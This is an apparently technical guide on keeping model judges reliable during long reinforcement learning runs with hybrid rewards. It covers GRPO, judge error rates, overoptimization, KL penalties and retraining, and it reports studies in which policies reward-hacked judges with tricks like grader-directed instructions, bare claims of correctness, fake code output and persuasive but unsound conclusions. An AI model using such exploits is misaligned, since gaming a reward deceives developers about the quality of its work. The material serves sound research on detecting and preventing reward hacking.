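# Keeping the model judge reliable in long reinforcement learning runs with hybrid rewards

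## How a hybrid reward works and what the judge adds

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces several answers to a task, a reward function scores each one, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Code can compute the score when a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or a program with tests. Many tasks are only partly checkable. For example, a data analysis can have correct figures but a wrong conclusion. For these tasks, developers often use a hybrid reward, which combines programmatic checks with a score from a judge, a model that reads and rates the answer. Judges make mistakes, and a long training run tends to produce answers that exploit those mistakes.

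### One training step

The model in training is the policy, and a single answer that it samples is a rollout. A widely used training algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In one step the policy samples a group of G rollouts to the same prompt and the reward function scores each of them. Every rollout then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

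Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one token's probability, and a penalty on KL divergence (a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved) keeps the policy near a reference model. Advantages depend only on comparisons within the group, so if all G rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

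Take as an example a policy that writes data-analysis reports. The prompt holds a sales table and asks why revenue fell, and the policy answers with a script and a page of findings. Code checks that the script runs and that the figures on the page match its output, and returns 1 or 0. The judge scores from 0 to 1 whether the conclusions follow from the figures. The reward is

R = 0.5 × check + 0.5 × judge

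Suppose that the policy samples four reports, and that the judge wrongly accepts one of them, report C.

| Report | Check | Judge | R | Advantage | Advantage had the judge rejected C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound conclusions | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.90 | +1.41 |
| B: unsound conclusions | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0 |
| C: unsound but persuasive | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.90 | 0 |
| D: script crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 | −1.41 |

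The update now pushes the policy towards C as strongly as towards A, and towards A less strongly than it would with a correct judge. It also pushes the policy away from B, even though B's conclusions are no worse than C's.

The formula has a further consequence that the equal weights hide. Once the policy has learned to write working scripts, all the reports in a group pass the check. They then share the same 0.5, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the division by the standard deviation cancels the other 0.5, the weight in front of the judge. The advantages come from the judge's scores alone, and they would be the same if the judge's weight were 0.1. So the better the policy gets at the checkable part of the task, the more of its training signal comes from the judge. (In a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, a smaller weight does still mean a smaller push.)

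### What the judge adds

A reward without a judge can still be exploited, at least when its programmatic checks cover only part of the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task verifiable by program wherever possible, because a learned reward is an imperfect approximation. But Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained five configurations of small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) with a reward that tested only whether a response met formal constraints, such as containing a set number of numerals. The average constraint score rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the quality of the answers, rated from 1 to 10 by a strong language model whose scores were not part of the reward, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Without the judge's half of the reward, the report-writing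 policy could likewise earn full marks with a table of correct figures and a sentence of filler under it.

Existing data-analysis agents divide the checking between code and a judge in different ways. In *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent links every claim in its answer to the variables and earlier claims that support it. Code can confirm that a linked variable exists but not that the sentence describes it truthfully, so a judge or auditor has to catch misleading descriptions. *CRAFT* (2026) describes an analytics agent whose reward is a weighted sum much like R, with execution as the primary signal and a judge's term for what the paper calls business alignment. *Sports Agent* (2026) instead separates the tasks, using execution to reward queries that have a reference result and a judge to reward open-ended analyses. The judge sees the sequence of database queries and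 their results but not the final written response, so persuasive prose can't influence its score, but the written conclusions go unscored.

How the two signals are combined also matters. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried a plain weighted sum on mathematics problems, with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the rule-based check. Accuracy on hard-to-verify problems was between 60.2 and 61.4 per cent. It reached 73.2 per cent when the check sorted the rollouts into passes and fails, and the judge's score adjusted each reward only within a narrow band around 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Under this design, a failing answer cannot receive a higher reward than a passing one. The bands would help the report-writing policy less, because its worst faults are in the conclusions, where the check cannot detect them and the judge still determines the order within each band.

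### Kinds of judge

The oldest kind of model judge in common use is the scalar reward model, a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train it on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer gets the higher number. The preferences can come from another model instead of people. To build the helpfulness reward for its reasoning model, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had an earlier model compare each pair of answers four times in random order, kept the pairs with a clear winner, and trained the reward model on 66,000 of them.

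A prompted language model can judge answers from instructions alone, without being trained as a judge. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) uses one for dialogue and writing, where it compares two candidate answers and returns "preferred", "tie" or "dispreferred". In *Sports Agent*, the prompted judge decides several times whether an analysis resolved the user's question, and the reward is the average of those decisions.

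A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained on preference data that included the reasoning leading to each score, and credits this with reducing the risk of reward hacking in specific tasks. *OpenReward* (2025) describes two later judges, JudgeLRM and J1, that were themselves trained by reinforcement learning. J1's developers turned ordinary prompts into judging tasks with a known correct verdict, so a program could reward the judge for reaching it.

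A rubric-based judge marks each of a list of weighted criteria as met or not met. For the sales report, the criteria might be "claims a cause only where the table supports one" (weight 3), "mentions the missing August data" (weight 2) and "names the month in which the fall began" (weight 1). A report that meets all but the August criterion scores 4/6. A rubric can fail even when the judge marks every criterion correctly. If no criterion covers sample size, a report that generalises from nine customers loses no points. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, distinguishes this misspecification from wrong verdicts, since a better judge fixes only the wrong verdicts. These kinds of judge overlap, and one prompted model can both reason at length and follow a rubric.

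### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a bad output that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. A false negative is a good output that it rejects, with a rate defined over the good outputs. For a judge with a graded score, someone has to choose a threshold for acceptance, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Tao and colleagues measured both on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are awkward to check by rule:

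| Scorer | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| math_verify (rule-based check) | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| general-verifier (generative model) | 50.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (reward model), accepting scores of 1 or more | 8.3% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of 7 or more | 37.6% | 18.1% |

The rule is strict and the reward model lenient, which is the usual pattern but not a fixed property of either. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the same reward model accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers, which researchers had made by corrupting right ones, and rejected 39.2 per cent of right answers. The two studies may have used different thresholds, but they also used different answers, and a judge's error rate depends on the outputs it judges. Training changes those outputs, so an error rate measured before the run may be a poor guide to the rate at step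 1,000.

A policy can learn to exploit the judge's false positives without knowing that the judge is wrong. When the policy samples a report with an unsound but persuasive ending and the judge accepts it, the update makes such endings more frequent. More of them then appear in the next groups, earn reward again, and become more frequent still. False negatives create no such loop because they do not reward bad work, but they slow learning and sometimes push the policy into odd habits. Gupta and Joshi, for example, mention policies that began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English.

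The loop starts only if the judge's error is systematic, meaning that it depends on some feature of the output that the policy can reproduce. If a judge errs at random, the average difference in reward between good and bad outputs shrinks to 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate). With rates of 20 and 10 per cent, the policy still gets 70 per cent of the signal, and the errors have no pattern for it to learn. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues, in which a planted false positive for the word "python" cut the policy's accuracy to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a clean checker. The policy did not exploit a planted error that fired only half the time.

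### The quality that the policy does not see

The policy's updates depend only on R, but the developer wants a good report. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between that true objective and the reward the proxy gap. Seeing the gap requires a gold reference, a more trusted measure of quality that is used only for evaluation, not in the reward. For the sales reports, this could be the judgment of an experienced analyst who reads fifty of them every hundred steps. In mathematics experiments, it is often the known answer, which the researchers hide from the judge. Yoon and colleagues used a strong language model's rating. A gold reference can also be wrong, and if it shares the judge's weaknesses, a policy that has learned to fool the judge may fool the reference too.

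Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition, from Skalse and colleagues, which requires true performance to fall. Under the broader definition, a run can contain hacking while quality is still rising. For example, the policy may be learning to analyse sales data while also learning that the judge gives higher scores to answers containing the phrase "a rigorous examination confirms". Overoptimization is training past the point where further gains in reward lower true quality. In an extreme case, Tao and colleagues trained against a reward model alone, and its average score kept rising while accuracy on a mathematics test fell almost to zero.

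### How long is a long run?

The simplest measure of a run's length is the number of training steps, or updates of the policy, but steps vary greatly in size. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts. A thousand steps with small batches may give a policy far fewer chances to find a weakness in the judge than a hundred steps with large batches.

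KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the two probabilities are equal, q is 1 and the estimate is zero. If the policy has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, q is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. Measuring change over a whole run requires using the starting model as the reference. The reference model in the training penalty is not always suitable, since DeepSeek-AI replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, which resets the distance to zero. KL divergence also does not distinguish a policy that has moved towards better reports from one that has moved towards more persuasive bad ones.

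The number of wrongly rewarded samples measures the danger most directly. If the policy writes 512 reports per step, 40 per cent of them have unsound conclusions, and the judge accepts 10 per cent of those, then about 20 reports per step earn reward that they should not, or some 20,000 in a thousand steps. A judge that looks accurate can therefore still reinforce a great deal of bad practice. Counting these samples requires a gold reference, but researchers have done it in small experiments. In one reported by Gupta and Joshi, ten runs against an unprotected judge produced a mean of 655 false positives and a median of 168, so a few runs must account for most of them.

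DeepSeek-AI dealt with the problem mainly by limiting the preference-based reward to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because more steps with it "may lead to reward hacking". A developer who needs a longer run has other options. They can keep the judge's weights and instructions fixed throughout, or retrain it on the policy's recent outputs, as *DeepSeekMath* did in 2024. They can also have several judges score each output together, use a judge that is stronger than the policy, or watch for reward that rises while a gold reference does not. The evidence on all these options is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use models from the Qwen family, few go beyond 32 billion parameters, and most concern mathematics. In such experiments the judge is often more capable than the policy or has a reference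 answer to compare with. Over a long run on reports like the ones above, it may have neither advantage, so it matters whether each practice still works once the policy is as capable as the judge.

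## A frozen judge and why accuracy falls while reward rises

The simplest way to handle the judge is to freeze it, keeping the same weights and instructions from the first step to the last. A report that earns 0.8 at step 100 would still earn 0.8 at step 2,000, so when the average reward on a fixed set of prompts rises, the cause must be a change in the policy. Developers can also rescore old rollouts and get the same result. The team doesn't have to train a second model during the run or collect new labels. The optimizer also works towards one fixed objective, whereas a judge that changed at step 500 might stop rewarding what the policy had just learned.

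Freezing the judge also has a drawback, because its flaws go unrepaired. If the policy can earn reward by exploiting a flaw at step 300, it can still do so at every later step.

### How quality rises and then falls

The standard account of this failure dates from when most judges were scalar reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a cheap substitute for human raters and treated its score as the gold reference. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each smaller model served as a frozen judge for a policy in training. The judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

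They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, and found that one formula fitted the curves well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and the logarithm is the natural one. A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means that the improvement wears off sooner. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

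R′(d) = α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, where it equals βd, or about 1.8. The curve is fairly flat near the peak. At d = 6 the gain is still 1.7, so a developer who stops somewhat late loses little. But at d ≈ 12.2, which is e times the peak distance, the gain is back to zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. Lowering β to 0.3 moves it from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106.

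When Gao and colleagues used no penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If that held throughout, a run whose quality peaked at step 400 would be back to its starting quality by about step 1,090.

Part of the gap between reward and quality comes from ordinary noise. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed, and the error has a quarter of the variance of the quality. Selecting for high scores then partly selects for lucky errors, so each extra point of reward brings only 0.8 of a point of quality on average. Quality still rises, but by less than the reward. It falls only if the relation between score and quality changes as the policy moves away from the outputs the judge was trained on. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer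 answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Similarly, a judge of sales reports might have learned that careful analysts add caveats, and then reward a report with a caveat in every sentence.

Quality also rises and then falls when there is no separate judge. Direct alignment methods train the policy on preference pairs, and the reward is implicit in the policy's own probabilities. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, using GPT-4's comparisons of summaries to measure quality. With a loose limit on KL divergence, most policies were at their best after a quarter of the training data. The 2022 formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic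 curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same judge and found that the larger policy did not exploit it more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score. This is mildly encouraging for runs in which the policy catches up with the judge, though it rests on two policy sizes. They also warn that the law may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward on purpose, which theirs were not.

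### Random and systematic errors

For judges that only accept or reject, the counterpart of noise is a random error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and on nothing else in the prompt or answer. The rate of random errors therefore stays constant as the policy changes, while the rate of systematic errors can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

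Random errors by the judge slow training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J for the share of the signal that survives such errors, which was 0.7 in the previous section's example. As long as J is positive, the policy ends up where it would have with a perfect judge, but it needs about 1/J times as many steps, or 1.4 times as many in that example. However, Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were random flips, although J was still 0.4. They also point out that with a KL penalty the final level depends on J, so longer training alone does not make up the shortfall.

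Systematic false positives can do permanent damage. Egashira and colleagues trained small models on long decimal sums, planted errors in the checker, and tracked true accuracy alongside the reward. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 per cent by about step 50. After that, almost every rollout earned the same reward, the advantages vanished, and accuracy stayed at a mediocre level. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also plateaued rather than collapsing, because the word does not interfere with the arithmetic. The planted error for "python", described earlier, led to collapse because the policy stopped calculating and instead wrote text that looked like code, followed by an arbitrary number as the code's output.

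Egashira and colleagues could not predict these outcomes from the initial error rate. In one comparison, an error pattern lopsided around the right answer caused a collapse, while a symmetric version that accepted strictly more wrong answers caused only a plateau. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), a study of policies that grade their own answers, compared kinds of error at equal rates. Errors that depended on the policy did much more harm than independent ones, and false positives did more harm than false negatives. Correcting every false negative helped less than correcting just some false positives.

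A frozen judge that always gives the same report the same score makes no strictly random errors, because the output determines every mistake. Many of its mistakes will still act like noise, because they depend on details too specific for the policy to reproduce. Egashira and colleagues introduced one such error, which was systematic but practically impossible to exploit, and it only delayed learning.

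### How pressure moves onto the judge

As the previous section showed, the judge alone decides the advantages once every rollout in a group passes the checks. Suppose that in a group of eight sales reports, with the same equal weights as before, four scripts crash, four run, and the judge accepts one of the four working reports. The accepted report's advantage is then 1.3 higher than that of a report that merely works. If all eight scripts work later in training and the judge still accepts one report, the difference grows to 2.8, although neither the judge nor its weight has changed.

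From that point on, every difference in advantage within the group comes from the judge. If it accepts a share q of the eight rollouts, each accepted rollout gets the advantage that Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give for such a group:

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

(The 7 appears because this version of the standard deviation divides by one less than the group size. The table of four reports in the previous section divided by the group size.)

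| Accepted rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |

A report that fools the judge is thus worth over four times as much when it is the only accepted one in its group as when five others are also accepted. Lone acceptances occur on prompts where the policy rarely writes an honest report that the judge accepts. On prompts where it usually does, one more accepted report earns little reward, and reports with a lower chance of acceptance than the group's average become less common over time.

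### Which flaw the policy exploits first

A judge may have dozens of flaws, but a policy can exploit only the ones it triggers. Lyu and colleagues therefore looked at exposure, which is how often the policy produces a flawed pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Exposure multiplied by the number of rollouts in a step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards from that pattern per step.

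The policy was a model with 1.5 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Its only reward was the verdict of a judge with access to the reference answer, while a hidden rule-based checker provided the gold standard for correctness. The researchers studied 14 families of worthless answers that others had already shown could fool judges, including stray symbols, bare assertions that the answer is correct, instructions to the grader, and opening lines with no solution after them. The starting policy produced such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. So before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the worthless patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples, and the shares rotated between seeds so that a pattern's frequency varied while the judge's false-positive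 rate for it stayed the same.

The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps, with seven judges and 256 rollouts per step. Three runs were controls without seeded patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when judge-accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest frequency in only 2.

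The difference is smaller if the aim is only to separate the patterns that the policy exploited from those it did not. A common measure for this is the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above an unexploited one. On the 24 runs with the four main judges, it was 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. Someone who knows only the judge's weaknesses can therefore make a good list of the patterns likely to be exploited, but predicting which comes first also requires knowing the policy's habits. Six additional runs confirmed this, each with just two seeded patterns, which made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one pattern and either frequency or false-positive rate predicted the other, and exposure was right every time.

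A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was close to useless as a warning that the policy would exploit it. Its AUROC was 0.379, which is worse than guessing, although accuracy can only rank judges against each other, not patterns within a run, and this limits how well it could do. For example, a judge fine-tuned for checking mathematics reached 97.9 per cent accuracy on the policy's own answers, compared with 93.3 per cent for the original model. On two of the worthless patterns, however, the fine-tuned judge accepted 63 and 61 per cent of answers, while the original accepted only 13 and 37 per cent. On the hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge with all three seeds and the original with only one. A test set of normal answers contains hardly any of the outputs on which the judge fails.

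Lyu and colleagues trained separately on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, 12 ended in exploitation. None did on easy problems, even for patterns whose exposure was several times as high as in some of the exploited cases. The judges accepted the worthless patterns equally often on both sets, but an accepted exploit on a hard prompt carried about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy prompt, as the formula above predicts. The two sets also differed in their mix of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole cause. If difficulty is the main cause, developers can protect a frozen judge to some extent by leaving out prompts on which the policy almost never earns an honest acceptance.

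### When a flaw takes hold

The time the policy took to exploit a pattern was roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's exposure, so a pattern with half the exposure took about twice as long. The patterns that the policy exploited first had each collected between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern that started with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step, but those runs lasted only 300 steps.

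The following extrapolation assumes that a flaw takes hold after being rewarded about 300 times and that the policy produces it at a constant rate until then. With 256 rollouts per step, a flaw that appears in 1 per cent of rollouts and that the judge accepts 80 per cent of the time is rewarded about twice per step, so it takes hold after about 150 steps. A flaw one-tenth as common needs about 1,500 steps. The line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their own results gives similar values, about 130 and 1,440 steps. A 300-step pilot run would therefore expose the first flaw but give no sign of the second.

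Both numbers are uncertain, especially the larger one, which lies far outside the range of the experiment. Reinforcement can shorten the wait by making the pattern more frequent well before it counts as exploited. In the main runs, rewards for the exploited patterns accumulated 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as the patterns' initial exposure implied. But a rare pattern may die out before it has been rewarded often enough to be exploited, because seeded patterns tended to fade unless the judge accepted them.

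Even the unseeded policy's rate of 19 in 174,760 would add up in a very long run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million rollouts, which at that rate would contain nearly 600 worthless answers of these kinds, spread over the 14 families, before any reinforcement made them more common. This is again only arithmetic, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a different model that trained on rule-based rewards.

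A programmatic check changes the exposure calculation for a hybrid reward. In the report-writing task, an answer of a few symbols fails the check, so it never earns the full reward. Exposure there should count only flawed outputs that pass the checks, such as a report with correct figures and an unsupported explanation. Unlike the patterns in the study, such reports are common from the start, because a model that is still learning to analyse data often writes them. Their exposure depends mostly on how often the judge accepts them, which nobody has yet measured in a comparable set of runs.

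### Whether patching one flaw is enough

Fixing the worst flaw found in an audit and keeping the judge otherwise frozen may not prevent exploitation. Lyu and colleagues imitated such a patch by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This changed nothing, because the policy exploited a different pattern, as it had in the original runs. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

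Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the pattern with the highest remaining exposure 30 per cent of the time, but it accepted 26 per cent of all the starting policy's answers on the same prompts. The pattern therefore earned hardly more reward than an average answer, and it never spread.

New exploits can also displace old ones without any patch. In three of the runs with two seeded patterns, the second pattern overtook the first 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first had taken hold. The second pattern's exposure at the start had been between 0.9 and 1.5 rewards per step, below the level that had seemed safe. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate. A pattern that the judge accepts even more often then gets a positive advantage,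 if the policy still produces it occasionally. Auditing the starting policy is therefore a good way to predict the first exploit but not the ones that replace it.

Patching many flaws together works better. Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning a judge before the run on misleading tokens found by an automated search reduced the mean number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. However, repeating the search on the fine-tuned judges revealed new tokens that the judges accepted between 9 and 31 per cent of the time. The runs used a single pairing of policy and judge, so it is unclear how long the protection would last with other pairings.

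How much a patch helps depends on which errors it removes. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one designated wrong answer for each. True accuracy ended at 84 per cent when the accepted wrong answer was the same for every problem, and at 97 per cent when each was accepted on only one problem, although the checker's error rate was the same. Because the problems share the model's weights, updates that reward or penalise an answer on most problems make it more or less likely on all of them. Two patches that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. For a judge of sales reports, this suggests fixing a weakness for confident endings, which any report can have, before one that affects only one kind of table. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the experiment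 shows how the effect can arise but not how large it is in a language model.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Quality falls once the policy has moved too far from where it started. A KL penalty discourages that movement, but Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on quality as stopping the run early. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the judge's score but not the gold score. The researchers noted that this result might depend on the training settings.

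Later experiments disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave no reasoning, with penalty weights from zero to 0.1. According to a much larger gold judge, the policy hacked the reward to a similar degree at every weight. But in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a KL penalty did prevent severe hacking on school mathematics, where a 1.5-billion-parameter judge was given the correct answer and scored the policy's answers from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the judge's score shot up while accuracy peaked early, and the policy began to fill its answers with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularization, which penalises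 large gradients and so favours solutions where small changes in the policy make little difference to the reward, gave a better final result than the KL penalty. The paper warns that gradient regularization could itself cause hacking for some reward functions.

One possible explanation is that the exploits differ in how far they are from the policy's normal output. Pages of stray brackets are very unlikely under the starting model, so a policy that produces them incurs a large penalty. A persuasive sentence at the end of an unsound report is ordinary prose and incurs almost none. Gao and colleagues noted more generally that a well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. If this explanation is right, a KL penalty will help least on the tasks where developers most need a judge.

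The mathematics of the penalty points the same way. With a penalty of weight λ, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward / λ)

Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the relative odds they had under the starting policy. If the starting policy writes nine sound reports for every unsound one among those the judge accepts on some prompt, the ratio at the optimum is still nine to one, whatever the value of λ. On a hard prompt where the starting policy writes two accepted unsound reports for every accepted sound one, the ratio stays at two to one. The penalty controls how strongly the policy favours accepted reports over rejected ones, but it does not change the proportion of accepted reports that are sound. Actual training does not settle exactly at this optimum, and Li and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers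 among the accepted ones could rise or fall, depending on how many prompts there were on which the same mistake was accepted and on the size of the update steps.

Stopping early is simpler and, on the 2022 evidence, about as effective. DeepSeek-AI did a version of this by using its preference-based reward only for the last 400 steps. A developer with a gold reference can evaluate checkpoints against it and keep the best one. The choice doesn't have to be exact, because scores change little near the peak. Without a gold reference, the developer has to set a limit on KL divergence in advance.

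Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how such a limit should depend on the amount of preference data behind the judge, a relation that the 2022 study had not pinned down. They prove, for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget. While K is smaller than log M, a larger budget brings further gains. Beyond that point the data has nothing more to offer, and further optimization only risks exploiting the judge's errors. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, so a thousand times as much data justifies about twice the KL divergence and brings about 1.4 times the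 gain.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reference. They trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then froze them. With noise-free labels, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gain, though a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well for the smallest judge. Instead of training a policy, they picked the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers, or reweighted the samples to imitate a policy under a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of many samples, so the result is more useful for deciding how much to extend a known safe limit after collecting more data than for setting the first limit. It also applies only to judges trained on preference comparisons. A prompted judge has no M to put into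 the formula, so the developer has to find the peak by measuring quality during the run.

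## Retraining the judge while the policy trains

The flaws of a frozen judge stay open for the whole run, and patching one of them in advance often just moves the policy on to another. Developers can instead keep repairing the judge as the policy changes. The loop has four steps:

1. Sample answers from the current policy.
2. Obtain labels for those answers, for example which of two reports is better.
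3. Update the judge on the new labels.
4. Train the policy further against the updated judge, and return to step 1.

Some developers run this loop in a few long rounds, and others update the judge at every training step. Whether retraining can keep up with the policy depends mostly on where the labels come from. Obtaining them is the hard part, because developers use a judge only when they have no practical and reliable way to score every answer. The judge can learn to catch the mistakes that currently fool it if the labels identify them correctly, but retraining on labels that miss the same mistakes teaches it to keep missing them.

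### How soon a flaw appears in the labels

Even perfect labels help only if the labelled batch contains the flaw. In the previous section's example, a flaw that appeared in 1 per cent of rollouts became common after about 150 steps. Suppose an experienced analyst labels 50 randomly chosen sales reports every hundred steps. The chance that the first batch contains at least one flawed report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 300 reports, of which only about three would have the flaw and give the judge something to learn from. Once a third of all reports have the flaw, a batch of 50 will contain plenty of examples, but by then the policy has learned it.

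The analyst can find flawed reports with fewer labels by labelling only reports that the judge accepted. If the judge accepts 30 per cent of all reports and 80 per cent of the flawed ones, flawed reports make up 2.7 per cent of the accepted ones, so about 110 labels give the same 95 per cent chance. Labels used to train the judge can no longer serve as a gold reference, so a developer needs a separate batch that the judge never trains on to check whether retraining has worked.

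### Labels from a more trusted evaluator

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining with a policy of 410 million parameters. The judges were scalar reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and also served as the gold reference, so the labels were perfect by the experiment's standard, which no real project can count on.

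In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the 7-billion-parameter model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new judge on these choices, always starting from the same base model. They then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on. They ran nearly all configurations with eight random seeds.

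In the study, a judge trained on all the comparisons so far led to better policies than one trained on only the latest 1,000, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But training on the latest 1,000 already worked much better than training on the first 1,000. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the first round's policies fell to negative gold scores, while the fourth round's stayed positive however the researchers combined the data. A fourth-round judge trained on only the latest batch had no more comparisons than the first-round judge, so a larger dataset can't explain its improvement. The later comparisons probably helped because they covered the kind of answers that an optimized policy writes.

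A sample drawn evenly from all rounds, the same size as one batch, did only slightly better than the latest batch alone. The advantage of keeping everything therefore seems to come more from the amount of data than from its variety. However, keeping everything means that training the judge in round k takes about k times as long as in round 1. If round 1 takes one unit of training time, four rounds take 10 units instead of 4, and twenty rounds would take 210 instead of 20.

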